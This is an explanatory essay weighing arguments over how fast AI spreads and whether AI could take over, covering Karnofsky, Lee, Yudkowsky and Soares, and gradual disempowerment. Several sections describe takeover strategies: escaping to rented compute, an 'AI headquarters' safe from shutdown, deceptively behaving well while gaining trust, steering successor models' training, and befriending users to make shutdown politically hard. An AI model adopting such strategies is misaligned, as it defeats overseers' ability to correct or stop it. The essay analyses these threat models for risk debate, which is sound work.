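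A company can offer a product to everyone at once, but people take time to change how they work, so the number of users can make adoption look faster than it is. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, and their use added up to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Diffusion takes longest, and the main example is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it saw no great gain in efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how firms hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms across many industries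 had to experiment.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI will avoid much of this delay because it is so general and so like a human colleague. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without rebuilding the office. This differs from electricity and probably explains why so many people have tried AI so quickly. But using AI this way also resembles the disappointing early phase of electrification, when factories changed their power source but kept their old layout. If the large gains from AI require firms to reorganise, easy adoption alone will not deliver them. AI could shorten the delay if it became good at redesigning firms, though managers, workers and regulators would still have to accept the new design.

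Some of those changes require many parties to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology has long existed and the harm from failing to modernise is now obvious.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the essay's best example of a technology that improved slowly because developers had to test it in public. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours. Driverless cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trials and the trials produced better data, but theirs took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of trials.

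The AI Futures Project attributes the delay in self-driving cars to poor learning. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so nothing about the world requires learning to take decades, and future AI may learn from as little experience as they do. This is right about learning, but it leaves out the time needed to prove that the machine is safe. Serious crashes are rare, so showing that a machine has fewer of them than people do takes a great many miles, however quickly it learned. Society gives teenagers a licence after a short test, but has chosen to be stricter with machines.

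Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless cars, has now driven enough miles to compare its safety with that of human drivers. Its own studies find that its cars have far fewer injury crashes over the same distance. Narayanan and Kapoor note the company's reputation for cautious expansion and voluntary openness, and think its safety record helped it succeed commercially.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and regulators complained that the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise then paused its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in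 December 2024.

The Cruise case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. Public authorities set the terms on which driverless cars operate, and California took Cruise's cars off the road within weeks of a crash. But the Cruise car had made a mistake that most human drivers would not make, so the case does not show that institutions would hold back a machine without such faults. The same regulators let Waymo keep its permits when Cruise lost its own.

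### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but a study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

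Most of these figures count people who use AI, not how much work they do with it, so they are open to the same criticism as the 40% figure for American adults. The doctors have bypassed their hospitals' purchasing committees, but they still hold the licence and sign the prescription. The AI Futures Project has a good reply about hours. It cites the suspicion that a government staffer used a chatbot to work out President Trump's 2025 tariffs, which arose because popular models produced a similar formula when asked. The government denied it. If it were true, one short session would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the hours Americans spent using AI.

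The objection is logically sound, because slow average adoption does not limit the fastest adopter. Whether that adopter forces others to speed up varies by industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains evidence on both sides. The boldest driverless car companies did not force others to speed up. Cruise lost its permits, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, by contrast, TikTok's heavy use of recommendation algorithms pressured its competitors to copy it, and regulators were slow to respond.

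Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to how easily people can trace harm to a product. A car crash has an obvious cause, whereas researchers still argue about what social media feeds do to their users. By that test, AI companies' use of AI in their own research is closer to social media. Outsiders cannot easily see it, and any harm might appear much later and somewhere else.

The AI Futures Project also considers these companies the most important adopters. They face little regulation, know their own models better than anyone and can use a new one immediately. The group expects them to reach recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, within two to ten years of its 2025 reply. Alexander and his colleagues consider this their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

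Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. They also doubt that AI will soon be able to improve itself. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", with early evidence from two case studies.

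Narayanan has since described the framework more cautiously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in July 2026, he said it was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. But this is a narrower claim than that the framework would still hold after recursive self-improvement, so much more depends on whether the AI Futures Project is right about self-improvement.

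Even if the loop happens, the AI Futures Project has to explain how a highly intelligent system inside a company gains power outside it. The group suggests that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, though it acknowledges that factories and robots are greater barriers. This answer assumes that superior intelligence can influence institutions, which is the point in dispute. Fast adoption within AI companies would make capability rise sooner, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that capability may rise without limit.

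The objection is stronger for governments and armed forces, because they already have power and could hand some of it to an AI without waiting for the rest of the economy. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. An army could give an AI system control of weapons with only its own commanders' agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's usual checks, such as customers who leave and regulators who revoke licences, do not apply to an army in the same way. They do not address this case, because they leave out military AI.

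## The view that AI can act through people and industry

An army could choose to hand power to an AI, and Holden Karnofsky expects companies to do much the same because it will make them money. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and joined Anthropic in 2025, set out the case on Cold Takes in 2022. In the essay, he considers only whether AI systems could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that join forces to attempt this, and leaves aside how likely that is.

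Earlier writers mostly based their arguments on superintelligence. Nick Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could manipulate human psychology and develop weapons capable of overpowering armies. Karnofsky takes this possibility seriously but does not think the danger depends on it. He argues that AIs able to do only what a person can do from a computer would be dangerous if there were enough of them.

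### How many copies

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetical operations once. Each copy then needs a far smaller number for every second it runs. Karnofsky adapted both figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need, and assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036. He put training at 10^30 operations and running one copy at 10^14 operations per second:

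10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

10^16 seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year ≈ 300 million years

Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. A copy running nonstop would also work more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee.

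This is a 2022 illustration, and the answer changes a great deal with the inputs. Karnofsky's training figure is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what would be available in 2036, and his running cost is about a tenth of her central estimate. The second row of this table uses her figures for both, and the last two rows show a much smaller training run:

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies running for a year |
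|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 300 million |
| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 300,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^15 | 30,000 |

AI companies rarely publish either number for their best models, but nobody has reported a training run anywhere near 10^30 operations, and recent runs are closer to 10^27. If human-level AI came from a run that size, its initial workforce would be the size of a large company's instead of a large country's. Conversely, Karnofsky says that his numbers would only get bigger if human-level AI arrived later.

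The calculation leaves out the computers that AI companies use to serve their customers, which would raise the total. Karnofsky treats 300 million as a starting point, because copies doing skilled work could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions, though that would depend on how many chips were available to rent.

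To answer the sceptics, Karnofsky also has to show that the 300 million extra thinkers could get the other inputs they need, such as materials and permits. If thinking is not the scarce input, they will have to wait for these like everyone else.

### The people on another planet

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation on Earth but can reach it only through the Internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about AIs without bodies for the same reason.

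Such people could sell research, trade on financial markets and operate machines remotely, and they could pay or persuade someone on Earth to do the rest. These are ordinary activities, and a reader commenting on Timothy B. Lee's work at Understanding AI noted that anyone with a remote job can already use their wages to hire people in cities they will never visit.

The comparison deals well with the objection that AI has no body. It is misleading about security, because the people on the other planet own it and nobody on Earth can switch them off, whereas AI systems run on computers that belong to humans. Karnofsky recognises this and says that hostile AIs would first need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could work without fear of shutdown. The comparison also assumes a united population, but several hundred million humans with a planet to themselves would probably have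 factions, some of which might warn people on Earth.

### Taking control and being given it

An AI could gain control in two ways, and the arguments for and against them differ. It could gather money, allies and equipment while anyone who noticed tried to stop it. Or people could put AI systems in charge of firms, machines and weapons because they benefited from it, in which case the AI would not have to seize anything.

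In his essay, Karnofsky expects that by default humans will do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful. He expects hostile systems to mostly behave well in the meantime, much as people planning a revolution avoid small, doomed attacks until they can act together.

If people were more cautious and ran very little human-level AI, Karnofsky thinks the danger would instead come from a single system that escaped its owners. Large amounts of computing power would be available to rent, and the system could use it to multiply. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Karnofsky reasonably warns that caution by AI companies would not be enough if anyone could rent the hardware. But an escaped system would start with very little, in a world that did not yet rely on AI, so it would meet the most resistance in this scenario.

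### Lee's arms factory

Lee had read Karnofsky's essay before writing his own article about superintelligence, but left it out for lack of space. He responded to it in the comments at Understanding AI. He could not accept its claim that AIs would develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, so he asked what an AI would do next if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers.

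An AI could not simply start building robot soldiers. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The factory would also need many skilled workers, who would realise what they were making, and some of them would tell the government.

A remote island would have no neighbours, but the AI would have to build a port and an airport before the factory. That might take years, and the American government would probably notice so many deliveries to a previously uninhabited island. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would need heavy equipment from larger sites. He concludes that governments would notice and stop any non-state actor that tried to build a top-tier military, however intelligent it was.

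Lee's argument is strongest where he grants that the AI has the money. The remaining obstacles are other people's suspicion and the time it takes to build things, and a bigger budget does little about either. Replacing his million workers with Karnofsky's 300 million would also not help much, since none of them could attend a permit meeting in person.

Lee's reply, which concerns a "non-state actor", works well against an AI that starts from nothing but much less well against one that already works for an established organization. Arms manufacturers already have permits, suppliers and employees who know that they make weapons, so an AI that managed production for one of them would not need to hide its work from the planning office. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs might strike a deal with a government, which would then have its own reasons to keep quiet.

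Karnofsky's AIs might also disable other people's equipment instead of building their own. In the Faster, Please! interview *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*, Lee recalls the Russian hackers who shut down part of Ukraine's electrical grid in 2015. Engineers bypassed the computers and restored power within hours. Lee takes this as evidence that the physical world is complicated and fairly robust. But the grid recovered because it still had engineers who could run it without the computers, and a company that automated those jobs would lose that protection.

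He is also sceptical about persuasion. He writes at Understanding AI that people are most open to those they know and trust, and that persuasion works better face to face than in text, whereas an AI "starts off with no friends". If a stranger began asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would soon tell them to stop answering. But an AI could become familiar to people over time. Karnofsky imagines AI companions that befriend many users over a long period and then tell them that the companies treat AIs unfairly, which could produce a small political movement. Sympathising with a chatbot is very different from helping it build weapons, but that sympathy might be enough to make it politically difficult to switch the chatbot off.

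Lee himself allows that an AI could one day make all of a society's high-level decisions, with humans carrying out instructions they hear through earpieces. In his conversation with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he adds that he hopes people would not put up with it.

### Rival AIs

Lee also doubts that one system would dominate. The article he defended at Understanding AI predicts a "pluralistic and competitive economy" much like today's, with many AIs working for many owners. Anyone under attack could ask another AI for help. The LessWrong post *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity* is more pessimistic but gives similar weight to the presence of other AIs. It argues that a rogue superintelligence could probably bide its time and defeat humans acting alone, so the outcome depends on what else it faces.

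This is a good objection to stories about a lone genius. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries is no help if their AIs have more in common with each other than with their owners. He would compare the number and resources of all the AIs with those of all the humans.

His reply has to explain why the AIs would end up on the same side. They might coordinate, if each expected to do better without human control and they could rely on one another to keep a bargain. But an AI that sought control for itself might gain more by exposing a rival than by helping it. The AIs might also share flaws, since companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same data. A shared flaw could make the defenders' systems fail when they were needed, without any conspiracy. However, it might only make all the systems unreliable in the same way, which would hurt the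 defenders without making the systems allies.

Karnofsky has since given this problem more weight. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be coordination problems, particularly between AIs at different companies. He still thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But he says the side with 90% of the resources usually wins, and that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. This is close to Lee's position, but it depends on most of the AIs being trustworthy.

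Large numbers of AI copies could also help defenders. Karnofsky suggests that within months, human-level AIs could do as much research on making later systems safe as millions of people would do in a year. He puts the chance of things going well at roughly even, although he thinks the world is handling AI about as badly as it could. He has a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, and his wife co-founded the company, so readers may want to consider this when weighing his claim that AI companies can reduce the danger.

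### An AI that waits

In the interview, Karnofsky also describes a different strategy for a hostile AI. He starts from a headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion about an al-Qaeda plot to sit back and enjoy the collapse of the United States, and suggests that an AI's best plan might likewise be to wait. It would be as helpful and honest as possible, never give anyone cause for alarm, and let people put it in charge of more and more. By the time it acted, it would be writing everyone's software and everyone would trust it.

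Lee's arms factory example doesn't apply here, because there would be no secret building to report and a respectable company would hold the permits. Researchers would have little evidence to show anyone, beyond perhaps some signs of deceptive reasoning inside the model. Open violence looks like a worse strategy, since people would respond by using AI less and watching it more closely.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that companies replace their models often, so an AI that waited might become obsolete, and its successor might not share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. It might then try to influence the training of later models or make deals with them, and each attempt would give people a chance to catch it. He concluded that people should guard the training process above all. The waiting strategy is therefore most dangerous if successive models share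 the same hidden aims without needing to coordinate.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans might lose control in the same way even if no AI had that goal. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements in AI could lead to this without a sudden leap in ability or a coordinated grab for power.

Their argument starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and the share paid to workers has been about 60% for over a century. Most people have money to spend because firms need their work, and firms make what people want in order to earn that money.

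States depend on their citizens too, as taxpayers and as soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their people. The comparison illustrates the danger but does not show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. Existing institutions may therefore strongly affect the outcome, as they did in Norway.

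Competition pushes firms and governments to hand decisions to AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that lets AI make faster and better decisions, and governments face the same pressure from other governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers who resist will eventually be replaced by those who do not. This could happen without any deception, even if everyone can see it happening.

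Correcting one part of the problem can make another part worse. If AI took most jobs, the state could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

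Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to reject badly controlled AI. That would offer little protection here, because in this account every system may do exactly what its owner asked, and the harm comes from the combined effect of many sensible decisions to use AI.

The argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly all kinds of work. As long as employers and armies need large numbers of people, those people keep some bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The paper is right to make that assumption explicit, because a long pause would give voters and legislatures time to respond. But progress would not have to be fast, since the pressures that Kulveit and his co-authors describe could work over many decades.

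It is also unclear whether the power that most people lost would go to AI systems or to the few people who owned them. Even those owners might not keep it for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. In all of these cases, AI would have gained its position by being cheaper and better at the work, rather than by outwitting anyone.

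### Keeping AI out of weapons and infrastructure

Lee accepts much of this. He told a reader at Understanding AI that if people put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, they would plausibly be in trouble. He proposes not giving AI control of weapons and other key infrastructure, and he thinks this is a better use of effort than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

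In the Faster, Please! interview, Lee says, for example, that a human should remain involved in operating any automated weapon. He also says that laboratories should make sure no automated system can order a pathogen, and that robots and driverless cars should be hard for an intruder to take over. Lee prefers such rules to regulating AI models because he doesn't know what test would show that a model was dangerous. Checking whether a person has to authorise a weapon's use is much easier for an inspector than finding out a model's goals.

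The policy also shows that his scepticism is conditional. He thinks a takeover is implausible if humans keep control of the physical systems that matter, and he is asking them to keep it. Karnofsky expects that, by default, they won't. The two men therefore disagree more about whether people will hand over that control than about what an AI could do with it.

Several of Lee's readers thought the policy would be too expensive to last. One argued that it would hold back AI throughout the physical economy, and that making AI share human aims would cost less if it could be done. Another suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity so that computers would still need people to maintain them. This reader admitted that the ban would have a huge economic cost and would work only if the majority could detect and punish anyone who broke it.

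Kulveit and colleagues expect every limit on AI's influence to face the same problem: the more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. A company may delegate decisions to AI even if the law was meant to prevent this. If only some countries limit AI's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see such limits as useful, but mostly as stopgaps. Lee concedes that people may lack the foresight and discipline to stop AI from ending up in charge.

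The pressure will be stronger in some areas than in others. Keeping nuclear missiles off the Internet costs almost nothing, and no business is losing money because of it. Insisting that people run power grids, ports and factories will cost more as AI gets better at running them. Keeping AI out of conventional weapons is harder still, because a country that holds back could lose a war to one that doesn't.

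## Whether thinking can replace experiment

Lee's plan to keep AI away from weapons and infrastructure assumes that a hostile AI would have to use machines people have already built. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could invent better ones. If it could do that in a few weeks, the need for permits and factory sites in Lee's arms factory example would hardly slow it down. Much therefore depends on how much of invention is thinking, which a computer can speed up, and how much is waiting to see whether something works.

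### Biology as a design language

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is biology. In passages that Understanding AI quotes, they write that understanding "the design language, the DNA and RNA" of custom biotechnology is harder than producing the tools. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would work out that language in under a week. They argue that since trees are already self-replicating factories that turn air into wood, anyone who understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories for other purposes.

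*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, makes the technical case that tiny, solar-powered, self-copying factories are possible. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins from about twenty kinds of building block. Essentially the same machine, given different instructions, makes the proteins of porcupines and bacteria. Algae are an existing example of such factories, since they are microscopic, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day.

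The supplement also argues that life falls far short of what physics allows, because evolution can only make small changes that help at each step. In giraffes, the nerve that controls the larynx runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour that makes it about fifteen feet long. An engineer could start again and use stronger materials than protein. In 1998 Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond-like pressure vessel that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work.

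These examples are good evidence about what is possible, but little evidence about how long it would take. On timing, the supplement offers only a "best guess" that the engineering is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that testing need not take long. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares call the specific technologies in their book speculative, though they are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. Others have done little to check the timing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* could name only one public attempt to estimate from explicit assumptions about AI how soon such a technology might arrive, and it concerned solar power.

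### Calendar time

Kevin Kelly attacks this kind of guess as "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into nanotechnology.

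Kelly objects that nobody could learn how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the answer isn't there and finding it takes experiments on living things, which respond at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. In a later essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), he adds that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Somebody then has to check against reality whether the missing part mattered.

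Protein folding has turned out to be a mixed example for him. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a natural protein's shape from its sequence, and it now does in minutes what could take a laboratory months or years. This made many experiments unnecessary, but AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over several decades. No comparable archive exists for most questions in biology, such as what a new drug does to people over ten years.

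### How much a mind can infer

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate what existing data can reveal. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, set in a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker in code. The message is a single frame, about four million bits long, of something like a film, and the next frame arrives ten years later. Scientists spend the decade working out what kind of space and what laws of physics could have produced it. They conclude that their universe is a simulation run by slow, rather dim beings, whom they outwit. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the beings stand for us.

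Yudkowsky accepts that the available data limits what anyone can infer. One bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so it takes at least twenty bits to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones. But he thinks this limit is far beyond anything humans have achieved. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

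Even in the story itself, the genius scientists need new observations, other people's experiments and someone to do physical work for them, although they need very little of each. After ten years they still have two leading theories, and they need the second frame to choose between them. The third frame forces a major revision of the theory they choose. When the humans reach the other beings' internet, they read the physics papers on it and then trick someone into mixing vials for them.

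In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the blogger titotal tests the claim about the apple. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract so weakly that in ten seconds each would move only about a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. (The post's own figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. In a video, two falling apples drop side by side without moving closer together, which looks like evidence against Newton. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction in a laboratory, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

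The blogger, a computational physicist, concludes that observations have to suit the question being asked, but admits that a real AI would know far more than the hypothetical one. An AI that had read every physics journal would not have to rediscover gravity from observations of fruit. It would still lack suitable observations for questions that the journals don't cover and for which nobody has yet built the right apparatus.

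*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives an example of people learning a lot from very little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six pixels by seven, about 168 bits of information. But they already knew his face from better pictures, and nobody could have worked it out from those pixels alone. As with AlphaFold, a little new data was enough because the relevant knowledge already existed.

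The reply is more persuasive about discoveries that people could have made earlier. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with passengers was in 1783. Lenses existed for about two thousand years before anyone used them to build a microscope. Similar discoveries could probably be made from today's scientific literature, and an AI that had read all of it would be well placed to make them.

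### Shortening the wait

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse reduces the trip to 72 minutes, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave an hour in the shop. The same calculation works for research:

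overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time waiting + share of time thinking ÷ speed-up of thinking)

If a team spends half its time waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed.

Their answer is that better thinking can also shorten the wait. An intelligent researcher may realise that old data already settle the question, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once and untangle the results. Sometimes the researcher can build a device that works whichever of ten guesses is right and skip the test. People already make this trade. Programmers try things constantly because mistakes are cheap to fix, whereas the engineers who build space probes think much harder before launch. (They also test the probe thoroughly on the ground.)

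Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Most of the mapping took place in the last two years, after methods and equipment had improved. This is good evidence that clever people can remove a bottleneck. But the project was reading DNA that already existed, so better machines could speed it up without having to wait for anything to grow or fall ill.

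General relativity is their example of a theory that hardly needed a new test. Astronomers confirmed it during the solar eclipse of 1919, but Einstein had already used it to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. An earlier explanation of the same oddity, however, was wrong. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, which people called Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. His reasoning was similar both times, and astronomers had to search with telescopes to learn that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

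*Think Twice* suggests that an AI could choose experiments better, run them faster, run more of them at once and use less material. It describes a robotic system that ran 1,536 chemical tests at once, each with 23 nanolitres of a compound, and suggests that an AI could test millions of hypotheses in one small building. Testing on that scale would greatly speed up any search that consists of many quick tests. It would help much less with slow experiments, because a thousand mice given a drug on the same day still take about two years to grow old.

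### Systems that nobody designed

Lee thinks the book's early chapters undermine its claim about biology. In them, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow an AI instead of crafting it, using a training process to adjust a vast set of numbers that nobody understands. They compare this to evolution, which gave peacocks tails that make it harder to escape predators. They say that a second run would produce something wildly different, and that you could not predict the details "no matter how clever you are". Lee agrees, and points out that living things are grown too. He expects that a superintelligence would, like everyone else, need slow, error-prone experiments to redesign them.

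The two claims in the book do not quite contradict each other, because the peacock example concerns what evolution will produce, whereas a genetic engineer studies an organism that already exists. Someone who could never have predicted the tail can still find out how it grows. But knowing how the parts of a cell behave now is not the same as knowing what they will do after a change that no cell has ever undergone. Lee's objection is strongest for large changes, which custom life forms would require.

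Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a designer need not copy life's complexity. The engineer Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which their supplement draws on, describes machines made of stiff parts whose behaviour is easier to calculate. But this answer weakens their best evidence, algae, which prove that self-copying factories made of protein are possible but not that anyone can make them out of diamond. Their suggested route also begins with ribosomes making the first tools, so the early work would still involve the messy biology that worries Lee.

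### Pinball

Physicists can put an exact limit on prediction in some systems. A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, shows how this works for a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. The disks are curved, so two balls on almost the same path leave at different angles. With disks of 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart, the gap between the two paths grows at least fivefold with each bounce:

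error after n bounces = starting error × 5ⁿ

If you know the ball's position to within a nanometre, and the error grows fivefold with each bounce, your prediction is wrong by about a centimetre after 10 bounces, because 5¹⁰ is just under ten million and there are ten million nanometres in a centimetre. If you measured the position a thousand times more precisely, you could predict only about 4 more bounces, because 5⁴ is 625.

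Heninger assumes an initial error the width of an atom and calculates that it grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. He treats atomic precision as the limit set by quantum mechanics, but the limit for something as heavy as a steel ball is less strict. This hardly affects the argument, since even a millionfold improvement in precision would make fewer than nine more bounces predictable.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the same reasoning more widely. Beyond about ten days ahead, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. The overall pattern is often still predictable. For example, a forecaster can know how wet a typical March is without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour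 unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they say the evidence on whole brains is unsettled.

Replies to this work point out that acting well often doesn't require long-range prediction. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos ruled out effective planning, humans could not plan either. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence would do little better than humans would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities in the world. The post also notes that control can make a chaotic system predictable. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, normally swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Heninger himself observes that expert pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for the ramps, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table.

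The pinball calculation shows why control helps so much. If a player could correct the ball's path after every bounce, an error of one nanometre would grow only to five before being corrected, and the game could go on indefinitely. But the player would have to touch the ball each time. Computers can steady the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor because they control magnets all around it. To steer an election or a war in this way, an AI would need to see events as they happened and keep intervening, and sceptics say it would lack the access to do so.

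Chaos is probably a smaller obstacle in biology than in politics. Cells work reliably even though their molecules constantly jostle each other, so much of what they do cannot depend on tiny details of that motion. The bigger difficulty is that nobody has yet measured many of the quantities a designer would need.

### What recent discoveries required

Mathematics needs almost no experiment, because the statement of a problem and the existing literature contain what a solver needs, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break codes, is similar. Designers usually publish their methods, so an AI can look for a weakness and test an attack on a computer. AI systems also found such weaknesses in 2026.

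Protein design needs a laboratory as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed shapes for small proteins that would attach to them. A specialised model then proposed the chemical sequences, and others helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the results of this and other experiments:

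| Task | Tested | Bound to target |
|---|---|---|
| New proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Sequences for three entirely new shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| New sequences for a known MDM2 binder | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| New sequences for a known VEGF-A binder | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| New sequences for a known PD-1 binder | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Redesigned antibodies for IL-4Rα | 182 | 128 (70%) |

Success was often much more common when the model began with a protein that already worked, but the PD-1 result shows that this was not reliable. Results for new proteins were also uneven, with 18 of the 35 successes on one target and only one on another. Software had already filtered the 322 candidates, but 287 still failed, and only laboratory tests showed which ones.

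An 11% success rate is still very useful. If each candidate has an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory needs to test about 26 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1%, it would need to test about 300. A modern laboratory can test either number in one batch, so better design may save a lot of material without saving much time.

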